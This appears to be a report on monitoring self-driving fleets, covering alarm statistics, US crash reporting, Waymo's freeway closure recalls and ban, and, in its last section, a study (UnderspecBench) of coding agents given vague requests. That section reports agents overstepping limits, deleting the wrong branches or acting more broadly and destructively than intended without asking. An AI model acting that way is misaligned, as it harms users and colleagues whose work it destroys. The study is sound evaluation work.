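Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its cars stay stopped for school buses with active signals in at least 99.99% of encounters. If the fleet encounters 10,000 such buses a week, the company should expect at most one illegal pass a week on average. If the rate were exactly 99.99%, four or more illegal passes would occur in only about 2% of weeks, so a week with four casts serious doubt on the claim, even if no child was hurt.

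An indicator can also test an assumption about people. For example, a safety case might assume that remote assistants answer 99% of requests within 30 seconds. Small backlogs during a concert or a storm could then show that the assumption was weak before a citywide power cut did. But an indicator can only test assumptions the company has written down, so it cannot test a claim about school buses if the safety case never mentions them.

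### Setting an alarm

Events vary from week to week by chance, so a company needs a rule for deciding when an increase is worth investigating. Suppose it expects 2 events of some kind a week. If the events happen independently at a constant average rate, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *k* events is

*P*(*k*) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / *k*!

where μ is the expected number. With μ = 2, the probability of 6 or more events is about 1.66%. An alarm set at 6 would therefore go off by chance about once in 60 weeks.

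If a new software release doubles the rate to 4 a week, the probability of reaching 6 in a given week rises to about 21.5%. The company then waits 1 / 0.215 ≈ 4.7 weeks on average for the alarm. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but lengthen this delay.

| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 events a week | 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
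| 6 events a week | 60 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| 7 events a week | 221 weeks | 9.0 weeks |

The right threshold depends on the event. A company might accept a false alarm every few months for illegal passes of school buses, but not for cars that park slightly too far from the kerb. The threshold also depends on how many alarms the company runs. With 50 independent event types, and each alarm set to give one false alarm every 60 weeks on average, it would average five false alarms every six weeks.

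Combining all the types into one count reduces the false alarms but can hide the fault. If the total is normally 100 a week, chance alone will often change it by 10 or so. If one type doubles from 2 to 4, the expected total rises only to 102, an increase too small to notice against that variation.

The company must also adjust for the amount of driving, because a fleet that doubles in size should have twice as many events even if its software hasn't changed. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. But the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

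### What event-free miles can prove

Sometimes the count is zero, and the company wants to know how much reassurance that provides. Let the true rate be λ events per mile. If events are independent, the probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such luck would have a probability of only 5%:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a fleet drives one million miles without an event, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the event's rate is below about 3 per million miles.

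However, only miles that include the relevant situation count. Suppose the cars met 300 stopped school buses in that million miles and passed none illegally. The upper bound on the chance of an illegal pass is then 3 / 300, or 1% per encounter. To lower that bound to 0.01%, the company would need 30,000 encounters without a violation.

The same formula yields the best-known estimate of how much test driving a safe car would need. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published by the RAND Corporation in 2016, used the US death rate for human driving as its benchmark. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives that rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, its developer needs

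*n* = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death did occur, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before cars go on sale.

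The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. In a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini points out this assumption but defends the calculation's conclusion. Self-driving car companies update their software often, and a single update can change how cars behave around school buses, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. Strictly, the count of miles should restart with each release. That seems too severe when most of the software is unchanged, but carrying over old miles requires an argument that the update did not affect the behaviour in question.

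### Crash reporting in the United States

NHTSA's Standing General Order is the main federal rule on reporting crashes of automated vehicles. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs until April 2028. It requires the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named (106 as of May 2026) to report a crash on a public road if the driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it. The reporting deadline depends on the outcome of the crash and the type of system.

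| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Five days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
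| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The company has five days to report a crash after hearing of it from any source, even if it hasn't checked the facts. A car can count as involved without touching anything, for instance if its sudden braking contributes to a crash between two others. But a crash under the order requires a physical impact, so the company doesn't have to report that a car drove past a stopped school bus or entered an empty construction zone.

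NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains why the agency kept these limits. Several commenters wanted changes, but NHTSA said requiring reports of near misses would increase the burden on companies. It expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports and 5,400 ADS reports a year, each taking around two hours to prepare. The agency can still investigate events that did not cause a crash, and companies must still tell it about safety defects. It also uses complaints and news reports, which is how it learned of the Atlanta school bus incident.

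The order doesn't require companies to report how far their fleets drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. According to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, Tesla's reports include five collisions that followed a remote operator taking control of a robotaxi, but Tesla doesn't disclose how often operators do this. Five collisions would be alarming if operators had taken control 50 times, but might not be if they had done so 50,000 times.

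The public also sees less than the agency does, because a company may claim that the software version, the written account of the crash and whether the car was inside its ODD are confidential. An outsider would need those details to tell a gap in scope from a training fault. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about redacted records of Level 2 crashes. According to NHTSA, companies also misclassified Level 2 systems as ADS, and ADS as Level 2, in some older reports.

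In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to extend by three years its approval for collecting the reports. The agency also plans to turn the order into a regulation. A separate rule, still at an early stage, would identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes", according to the Office of Management and Budget. On June 26, 2026, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

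### In-service monitoring under the UN rules

The UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to monitor their systems' performance continuously after deployment, report on it, and run an audited safety management system over each system's whole life, according to UN News. GlobalAutoRegs reports that drafts of the rules relied more on these processes and on the safety case, the manufacturer's argument that the system is safe, than on pass-or-fail tests. Field monitoring therefore matters more, because regulators would use it to check whether the safety case still holds.

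A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object to UN Regulation No. 185, which the UN forum voted on in June 2026. If no more than one-fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. The United States is not a party to that agreement, so the regulation would not apply to Waymo's cars in Austin or Atlanta.

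Much of the practical detail is also unsettled. A spring 2026 list of further work included how to carry out in-service monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, the European Commission proposed amendments to the monitoring provisions, and the United Kingdom raised questions about what a company should report after a car stops itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance document on applying the rules, which also covers monitoring after deployment, went to the forum's November session. Until regulators agree on definitions, two companies that both monitor their fleets continuously could report very different numbers of near misses.

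Japan has asked the regulators to consider how hard it is to find the root cause of an accident in an end-to-end system, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Monitoring could show that cars with such a system brake too late near schools, but not why.

### Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers

The best evidence that a driverless fleet can crash less than human drivers comes from Waymo. Its June 2026 analysis covers more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). About 80.6 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 67.1 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 51.8 million in Los Angeles, 15.8 million in Austin and 5.4 million in Atlanta.

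The company counts all its crashes, whoever was at fault, and compares the rate with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas and period. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any reported injury. Including every crash avoids arguments about blame, and airbag deployments are hard to overlook or to exclude by changing what counts as a crash.

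The percentage for serious injuries is based on a small number of crashes. Waymo estimates 47 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 50. A count of 3 is consistent, at the 95% level, with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8. If the human figure of 50 is exact, the reduction is therefore between about 82% and 99%. Uncertainty about the human figure would widen that range, but the figure would have to be more than five times too high before the advantage could plausibly disappear.

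Results for single cities are less certain. Average human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious-injury crashes over the 5.4 million miles Waymo drove in Atlanta, so even zero such crashes would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer there. Waymo charts results only for cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison and shows 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates.

An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles compared 11 types of crash. Waymo says the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. This breakdown is more informative than a single total because it shows that the improvement did not all come from one easy type.

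NPR reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that the most catastrophic crashes are rare. Comparing the cars with human drivers in the same areas answers part of the first objection, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform elsewhere. Waymo also describes its human benchmarks as rates for surface streets, so they are of little use for judging how the cars drive on freeways.

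The objection about rare crashes is strongest for deaths. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving Waymo's cars over those 220.6 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still above the rate of 1.09 in the RAND calculation. The data support a claim about serious injuries much better than one about deaths alone.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers serve as the benchmark. An average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right benchmark for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent, if they replace a typical mix of drivers. Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days at 4 million miles a week. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, careful friend needs a stricter benchmark.

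### How a good average can hide a systematic failure

A crash rate is an average over all the situations a car meets. If situation *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the miles and has a crash rate *r*ₖ, the overall rate is

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ.

A rare situation has a small *w*ₖ, so even a very high *r*ₖ may barely affect the total. Suppose human drivers crash at a rate of 1 in every situation, while a driverless car crashes at a rate of 0.05 on 99.9% of its miles and 20 on the remaining 0.1%. The car's overall rate is 0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.07. It crashes 93% less often than human drivers on average, but 20 times as often in one kind of situation.

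When one human driver misjudges a closed lane, other drivers may still judge it correctly, but cars with the same software would tend to repeat that failure whenever the same conditions arose. The average crash rate does not show this pattern, and mistakes that have not yet caused a crash do not affect it.

Waymo's filing, for example, reports 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days. If its fleet was still driving at least 4 million miles a week, that is at most about one incident per 2 million miles. But most of those miles had no closed freeway lane to enter, so the rate per mile doesn't show how often the cars failed when they met one. The same 11 incidents would mean they failed at about one in 900 closures if they met 10,000 in that time, or more than one in five if they met 50.

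California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway incidents an "imminent hazard" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways, the Los Angeles Times reported. Waymo's cars could be considerably safer than human drivers overall and still be unfit to drive past freeway construction.

To find such a failure, a company needs to count how often its cars meet each kind of situation and how often they handle it wrongly. Encounters are often harder to count than mistakes, because a car that fails to recognise a closed lane may not record that it met one. Engineers can look for unrecorded encounters by comparing the cars' routes with road agencies' lists of closures and school districts' bus schedules. For a situation that nobody has thought to list, they have to start from individual reports, such as a driver's video of a robotaxi on the wrong side of the cones.

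## Restricting scope and testing repairs

A company that finds a fault can keep its cars away from the situations that trigger it, change how the cars behave in those situations, or do both. Waymo did both after its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, but by October they were entering closed freeway lanes again.

### The spring incidents and the June recall

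Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It had carried employees and guests on freeways for more than a year and tested its cars on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Closures were a foreseeable problem, since one of Waymo's engineering directors told reporters before the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

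NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, is the main record of what followed. On April 11, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on April 19 five more cars did the same. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes in a different way, by driving between the cones that marked off the lanes beside them.

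A passenger who rode through a construction zone that month told CBS News that lanes were merging all around and that the car sped up despite signs, lights and police (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to issue a recall.

Waymo said the cars in the May incidents may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that doesn't recognise the zone needs better perception, but one that recognises it and enters anyway, perhaps to get away from a truck merging towards it, needs different priorities. Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars had each problem.

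The new software addressed both causes. It recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one.

Reports differ on when the cars returned to freeways. According to the filing, Waymo began installing the software on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the start of the return to July 29, in Phoenix. The later date may be when passengers could book freeway rides again, since the filing refers only to "freeway operations".

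### The autumn incidents and the freeway ban

Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo's second filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. These presumably include what happened on November 5, when three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, Waymo narrowed its cars' scope to reduce their exposure to freeway closures, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports. Three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on November 9.

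| Waymo's response | Date | Next known incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary freeway restrictions, then better awareness of closures | After April 20 | Seven cars on May 18 |
| Freeway restrictions, then new software | May 19 to June 29 | Eight incidents from October 1 to November 6 |
| Narrower scope to avoid closures | November 6 | Three cars on November 9 |

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The order became public on November 17, and Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. On November 19, it filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

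### Police signals and the traffic break

The DMV also cited an incident that involved no construction. On November 6, the California Highway Patrol was using patrol cars to hold back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a procedure called a traffic break that lets crews clear debris. A driverless Waymo passed the waiting traffic and briefly used the shoulder as it tried to get around the patrol cars. Several officers had to block it with their cruisers, Freedom Bunker reports.

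On the same day, Waymo finished an update to make its cars respond better to police directing traffic by hand. The update is the remedy in a companion recall that Waymo also filed on November 19, also covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall followed the May 8 collision in which a car moved off after losing sight of an officer who had stopped it. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report that probably describes the same collision. It lists an 8 mph crash in Austin with property damage and no reported injuries. Waymo began installing the update in mid-September, about four months after the collision.

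The I-280 incident doesn't prove that the update failed, because the update concerned manual signals at intersections and the officers on I-280 gave their instruction mainly by how they drove. The June freeway software had also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to NHTSA's recall report, that improvement applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Both updates dealt with police, and Waymo had installed both across its fleet, but a patrol car slowing traffic for debris may have fallen outside the scope of either one.

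### Why a repair can miss similar cases

Engineers usually start a repair from recordings of what went wrong. Many changes will correct the recorded cases, but some may fail at other sites. Suppose a detector has a range of 60 metres and reports a closure when it detects at least five cones. If the cones in every recorded incident stood 12 metres apart, it would detect 60 / 12 = 5 cones and pass every test based on those incidents. At a site with cones 20 metres apart, it would detect only three and miss the closure. A learned detector contains no explicit cone count, but training on a few sites can produce an equally narrow rule.

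The 13 spring incidents probably covered fewer than 13 different situations, because they fell on only three dates. If the five Phoenix cars on April 19 all passed the same signs, engineers have five recordings of one closure. When the cars in a fleet share software, engineers can collect many examples of a mistake from only a few of the situations that cause it.

Waymo's descriptions of the defect became broader during the year. The April incidents involved ramps, the June recall covered "freeway construction zones", and the November recall covers closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]". A lane can be closed without any construction, so the new description covers more of the situations where a car should stay out.

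An even broader requirement would be to stay out of any part of the road that is closed to traffic, whether it is marked by a sign, a row of cones or a line of patrol cars. But a car that followed this too rigidly would get stuck when an officer waved it through the cones. The designers therefore have to return to the specification and define who can reopen a lane and how the car should recognise that person's signal.

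### How an update can change other behaviour

In hand-written software, an engineer can often add a case for cones without touching the code for bicycles. A neural network uses many of the same parameters for both. Training it on more road closures adjusts those parameters, and the network may get worse at handling situations missing from the new examples. Mixing old examples into the training reduces this risk, but only for behaviour those examples cover.

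Other components can also change their behaviour without retraining, because they receive different inputs. Waymo's August 2025 release changed a prediction about other road users, and its cars began driving past stopped school buses. A better closure detector could have side effects too. In an invented example, a fleet passes 100 closures and 100,000 open stretches of freeway each day.

| Detector | Closures found | Open stretches wrongly reported as closed |
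|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100,000 |
| New | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100,000 |

The new detector finds nine more closures a day and causes 90 more false alarms. If the car slows down whenever it might be in a construction zone, as Waymo's has done since June, each false alarm makes it slow down for no reason in fast traffic. The update may still be worth making, but engineers who tested it only on closures would not see the added false alarms.

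### Regression tests and simulated variations

A *regression test* runs new software on a situation with a known right answer, to check that it responds correctly and that an update has not introduced an error. For the freeway repair, the tests should include the spring incidents along with thousands of ordinary scenes, such as open lanes beside parked construction trucks. Playing back the recordings is not enough, because if the new software brakes earlier than the old, the recorded images no longer match the car's position. A simulator therefore has to generate what the sensors would have recorded.

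Passing a test built from recorded incidents shows that the new version handles those incidents in the simulator. It is weak evidence that the software can handle other road closures, particularly if the engineers trained it on the same recordings. They can reserve some incidents for testing, but they should hold back every incident from a given site. If they train on recordings from four cars at one closure and test on a recording from a fifth, the software may pass because it has memorized that stretch of road.

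Regression tests are also poor at ruling out rare side effects. If the software brakes needlessly in none of 10,000 randomly chosen open scenes, the upper bound on the rate of needless braking is still about 3 in 10,000. That would allow up to 30 needless slowdowns a day in 100,000 such scenes.

Engineers can simulate variations of the original incidents to see how widely a repair works. For the May 18 closure, they can vary the spacing of the cones, the light, the car's speed, the traffic beside it and the number of cones knocked over. Four values for each of these five features give 4⁵ = 1,024 versions. If the car fails whenever the cones are more than 18 metres apart, the engineers have found a limit that no recording had shown.

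The variations cover only what somebody thought to vary, so a thousand versions of a coned-off lane won't test how the car handles a traffic break. The simulator may also draw cones that are easier to detect than real, dirty ones in headlight glare. The share of versions the car passes doesn't give its failure rate on the road, because some versions are more common there than others.

### Silent running and staged release

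Engineers can test the new software on real streets before it controls a car. In *silent running*, often called shadow mode, the old version drives while the new version receives the live sensor data and calculates what it would do. If the two disagree in one scene in 10,000, two million scenes will produce about 200 disagreements for people to review. This is a good way to find needless slowdowns, because it uses ordinary traffic that nobody selected or simulated.

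However, when both versions miss a traffic break, their outputs match, so nobody reviews the scene. Silent running is also an open-loop test, because the new version never controls the car. If the new version would have braked when the old one didn't, engineers can't see whether braking would have worked or caused a different problem.

A *staged release* lets the new version drive, but only in a few cars at first. It tests the whole system in real traffic while limiting how many cars a bad update can affect. Waymo installed its school-bus fix in stages over 12 days in November 2025, and the June freeway software took 13 days to reach every car.

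A short rollout can catch a serious new fault, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. Waymo's 11 autumn incidents occurred over 40 days, a rate of 0.275 a day. If a company with that rate gave 10% of its cars an update that had no effect on the rate, it should expect about 0.19 incidents among those cars in the first week and would have an 82% chance of seeing none. Those cars would have to go about 109 days without an incident before the company could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. If the whole fleet had the update, 11 days would be enough. These figures assume that incidents are independent, but several cars often enter the same closure, so the real wait would be longer.

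For the same reason, the 14 weeks from June 25 to October 1, 2026, were too short to show that the repair had worked, even if no car entered a closure in that time. Waymo's original freeway software had been in public service for about five months before the first incident listed in the June filing.

A slow rollout also leaves the remaining cars with the old fault for longer. In 2024, while Waymo was releasing a series of improvements to stop its cars hitting gates, chains and similar barriers, it told NHTSA of nine more such collisions between February 28 and December 11. The version that Waymo credits with a large reduction in such collisions is dated November 7 but did not reach the whole fleet until December 26, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*. The last of the nine collisions happened during that rollout, so the car may still have had the old software.

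### Narrowing the scope or fixing the behaviour

Restricting where cars drive takes effect sooner than a repair and is easier to verify. If driverless cars stay off freeways, they cannot enter closed freeway lanes. The company can use the cars' locations to confirm that they are staying off freeways, without understanding the fault.

A narrower restriction may lack that advantage. A map is enough to keep cars off all freeways, but avoiding closures requires knowing where they are. Road agencies publish many planned closures, but crews start late, move cones and close lanes after crashes. Waymo's restriction of November 6 presumably depended on such information, and three cars entered closed lanes three days later. Where a car can't reliably detect a dangerous condition, a broader restriction may be the only kind that works.

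The cruder boundary removes more service. Freeways had cut some Bay Area ride times by as much as half, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeway access could change the cars' routes, the length of rides and their cost compared with Uber or Lyft. Some of the risk also moves elsewhere, because city streets have lower speeds but more intersections and pedestrians, and a passenger who finds the trip too slow may drive instead.

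A restriction can create a new problem at its boundary. In April 2024, one of Waymo's driverless cars met a closed road beside a Highway 101 on-ramp in San Francisco. Its only other route was onto the freeway, but Waymo then used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver, so the car pulled over in an area blocked off by cones. Other vehicles followed it in. Six Waymos were involved, and clearing them took about half an hour, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

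The company also gathers less of the experience it needs for a repair. Waymo says it will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, but a small test fleet encounters fewer unexpected situations. If 100 test cars drove as much on freeways as the average car in a fleet of 4,488, they would take nearly five years to encounter as many closures as the whole fleet did in those 40 days. Waymo can make this much shorter by sending test cars to known closures or building its own on a closed course, but these methods won't produce many unexpected closures. If a specialist takes over early, Waymo may also not learn what the software would have done.

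If a fault could kill a road worker, losing service and experience seems acceptable while engineers look for the cause. These losses are harder to justify once there is strong evidence that the repair works, because they grow every week.

### California's rules and the dispute over the ban

Rules the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, allowed it to bar Waymo from freeways only. The rules let the DMV place targeted operating restrictions on a driverless fleet for public safety, and they let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, Freedom Bunker reports. The ban applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. Waymo can still run its surface-street service, which it puts at more than half a million trips a week.

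The DMV justified the ban by saying that incidents recurred in November despite an earlier restriction and the corrective action Waymo had taken over those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban has no end date, but the DMV will consider lifting it once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

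Waymo stresses that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and says its cars outperform comparable human drivers. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo calls the two November recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology. Filing a recall is a standard step, but a second recall for much the same behaviour within six months means the first remedy was insufficient.

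Transport unions and road workers' associations have renewed their warnings about driverless cars near maintenance crews, according to Infobae. They argue that accidents are often prevented by eye contact and gestures between workers and drivers, which a car without a driver can't offer. State Senator Dave Cortese had objected to the pace of Waymo's expansion even before he learned of the freeway launch. He told Baron that the company was taking a "tremendous risk" by growing so quickly with so little local control.

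The absence of collisions offers Waymo only limited support. None of the 13 spring and 11 autumn incidents ended in a collision, but with so few incidents, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a crash per incursion is about 12%. The true bound is higher because cars entering the same closure are not independent cases. Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers also cover surface streets, where the ban still allows its cars to drive.

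The DMV's demand for "effective corrective actions" does not specify how much evidence would be enough. Even if Waymo's supervised cars encountered 300 varied closures and entered none, the upper bound on the chance of entering a closure would still be 1%. At that rate, a fleet that met 50 closures a day would enter one every two days on average.

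## Software agents given incomplete instructions

A driving company writes its cars' ODD, then tests and revises it for years. A software agent built on a language model gets much of its scope from the person using it, often in a single sentence. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether such agents refrain from acting when they should, gives the example "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. Since the user sets the scope here, an action is unintended if the user would reject it.

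Coding agents, which run commands on a computer, consist of a language model and a program called a harness. The model reads the request and proposes a command, and the harness runs it and returns the output. They repeat this until the model finishes. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are harnesses. Users can require their approval before each command or let the harness run all commands without it.

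Incomplete scope is normal for software agents, but it is easier to fix than in a self-driving car. The person who typed the request usually knows what they meant, and the agent could find out by asking one question.

### How UnderspecBench works

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents respond to harmless but incomplete requests. Their test, UnderspecBench, has 69 families of routine software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work on a project's code), undoing a release or silencing an alert. They based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

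For each family, they varied the wording in three ways. Intent clarity, with four levels, is how explicitly the user states the action. Target certainty, also with four levels, is how precisely the request identifies the object. Blast radius is how far the consequences reach, and its two levels are a contained system and a shared one where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it. This makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family, or 69 × 32 = 2,208 prompts. The files, tools and correct action stay the same across all 32, so apart from chance, any difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

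The following requests are an invented illustration of how one task can lose information.

| Request | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "Delete the branch login-test-old from the practice project. I made it and no longer need it." | Nothing |
| "Delete the old test branch from the practice project." | Which branch |
| "The old test branches in the practice project are a nuisance." | Which branch, and what to do with it |
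| "The old test branches in the live website's project are a nuisance." | The same, but a mistake could affect customers |

Suppose the project contains three old test branches, and two of them belong to colleagues. An agent that deletes only login-test-old achieves what Ji and colleagues call a *safe success*, because it performs the intended action and nothing more. If it deletes a colleague's branch instead, it has acted on a *wrong target*. *Overscope* means that the action was broader or more destructive than necessary, even if it included the right object, as when the agent deletes all three branches.

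A program scores each run by comparing the system before and after it, so an agent gets no credit for describing its work well. Stopping to ask a question does not count as a safe success, but a separate count records how often agents do this.

### How often the agents overstepped

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of harness and model, all with permission prompts switched off.

| Harness and model | Safe success, all runs | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, runs with an action | Asked a question, all runs |
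|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

Ji and colleagues write in their abstract that 55.8–67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary. In the body of the paper, they apply these figures only to runs in which the agent acted, which matches their detailed results. Across all runs, 27.0–46.3% violated a boundary. This lower range estimates how often one of these requests leads to a violation. Once an agent has acted, the higher range applies, so there is little reason to trust what it did.

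DeepSeek-v4 had the highest number of both safe successes and oversteps because it acted in 83% of its runs. When it acted, it was about as likely to overstep as most of the others. A test that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first of the five.

### Why an unclear target did the most harm

The next table compares the two ends of each scale, averaged over the other two scales. The last two columns cover only runs in which the agent acted.

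| Change in the request | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, from explicit to very vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
| Target, from exact to very vague | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Consequences, from contained to wide | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

With an exact target, agents acted in 70.9% of runs and overstepped in 32.1% of those, or about 23% of all runs. With the vaguest target, they acted in 59.5% of runs but overstepped in 91.4% of those, or about 54% of all runs.

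When the target is clear, an agent can often work out what the user wants done. If a user names one expired lock on a file and complains that it is blocking their work, the obvious remedy is to remove the lock. A clear action doesn't make up for a vague target in the same way, because "delete" fits three old branches equally well. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible target from what they found nearby and acted on it without checking.

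Warnings about wide consequences changed almost nothing. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch the user means, whereas a warning indicates danger but doesn't identify a missing fact. However, the pooled figures may make the agents look more reckless than they were, because they include clear requests. A user who asks an agent to delete a named branch in a live project presumably wants it deleted. Comparing the two levels only where the target was vague would be more informative.

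For unclear requests, the consequences should matter a great deal. Let *q* be the probability that the agent's guess is right, *H* the cost of acting on a wrong guess and *c* the cost of asking. If the answer removes all doubt, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*)*H* > *c*.

If answering a question takes the user one minute and undoing a mistake takes ten, the agent should ask unless it is at least 90% sure. If undoing the mistake takes 1,000 minutes, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

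Overscope rates were higher for tasks with a wider actual reach, even though the warnings had no effect. When the right action changed one self-contained object, the rates ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%, depending on the type of task. They rose to 59.8% for tasks involving deployment and network traffic, and to 77.2% for infrastructure. A small edit to a shared traffic rule can redirect traffic for every service that uses it, including services the user never mentioned.

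### When agents ask questions

Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex, its developer's harness, but in only 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan or doing a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking questions, and they advise users to choose a harness that has one.

Their own results only partly support that advice. The model overstepped in about a third of runs in both harnesses, and its safe successes fell from 25.3% in OpenCode to 15.5% in Codex. Many of the extra questions therefore seem to have replaced correct actions rather than wrong ones. A real user would have answered the questions, and some of those runs might then have succeeded. But a user who has to answer needless questions may stop reading them.

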